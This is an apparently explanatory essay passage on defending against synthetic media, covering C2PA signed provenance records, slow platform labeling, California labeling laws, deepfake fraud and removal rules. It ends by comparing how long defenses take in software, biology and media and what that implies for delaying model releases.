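Labeling media doesn't depend on spotting mistakes in it. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or an editing program attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has been edited. Anyone can check the signature, which no longer matches if somebody alters the file without updating the record. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organizations founded the coalition behind the standard in 2021, and it published the first version in January 2022. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a related approach in biology, a Google DeepMind prototype that hides a mark in AI-designed proteins. The mark could help DNA companies judge an order.

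The standard works, but adoption has been slow. Leica sold the first camera with it in October 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phone began attaching the record to every photo in August 2025. Platforms often remove the record or don't show it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labeled Sora video to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this. The same year, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on major platforms, which labeled about 30 percent of them.

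At that rate, a viewer can infer very little from a missing label. Suppose half of 100 posts are AI-made and the platform labels 30 percent of those. The unlabeled posts then include 35 AI-made ones and 50 genuine ones, so 41 percent of them are AI-made, compared with 50 percent of all posts. People who trust unlabeled posts more because labels exist could end up worse off.

Laws may speed this up. California requires large AI providers to mark what their generators produce starting August 2, 2026. Large platforms must show this information from January 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones must offer it from 2028. If people keep a phone for about four years, most photos could carry a signed record in the early 2030s, roughly a decade after the first version of the standard. Criminals can still use open-weight generators that add no mark.

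Some of the worst harms don't depend on deception. A fake sexual image hurts the person it shows even if everyone knows it's fake. The useful defense is quick removal, and a May 2025 US law gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a request. Fraud needs a different response. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. A rule that staff must confirm large payments by calling a known number would protect against this however good fakes become, and a company can introduce it in a week.

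### The head start each field would need

Software, biology and synthetic media all have some quick defenses and some very slow ones:

| | Software | Biology | Synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast defense | Browser update, in days | Portable air filters and masks, in days to weeks | Payment checks, in days to weeks |
| Slow defense | Hospital equipment, in months to years | Vaccines worldwide, in two years or more; ventilation, in decades | Signed photos from most phones, in about a decade |
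| Who must act | Software makers, then owners of each system | DNA companies, governments, building owners and the public | AI developers, phone makers, platforms and viewers |
| Whether harm is reversible | Often, if backups exist; not for stolen data | Not for deaths, and an outbreak can spread far beyond its target | Sometimes for money; rarely for intimate images or an election |

Basic biological defenses would take at least two to three years. If Congress passed a screening law early in 2027, officials took a year to write the rules, and companies then had 340 days to comply, every American seller would have to screen from about the start of 2029. Other countries would still need their own laws. Two to three years would also be enough to develop and stockpile some vaccines and protective equipment. Improving the air in most public buildings would take more than ten years.

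No staggered release of 2026 came close to that. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, and a similar lag in biology would end the head start before the new American policy was fully in force. Biosecurity therefore depends much more than software security does on filters that keep working and on keeping dangerous materials hard to get. The case for long restrictions is also stronger in biology, because a mistake could kill people who had no part in the decision and no way to protect themselves.

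For synthetic media, payment checks would have needed a head start of three to six months, a removal process perhaps a year, and labels about ten years. But anyone has been able to download a capable image generator since Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, so developers can now delay only further improvements. Holding back a better video model for six months could give a bank time to stop trusting video calls, but it would hardly increase the number of phones that sign their photos.
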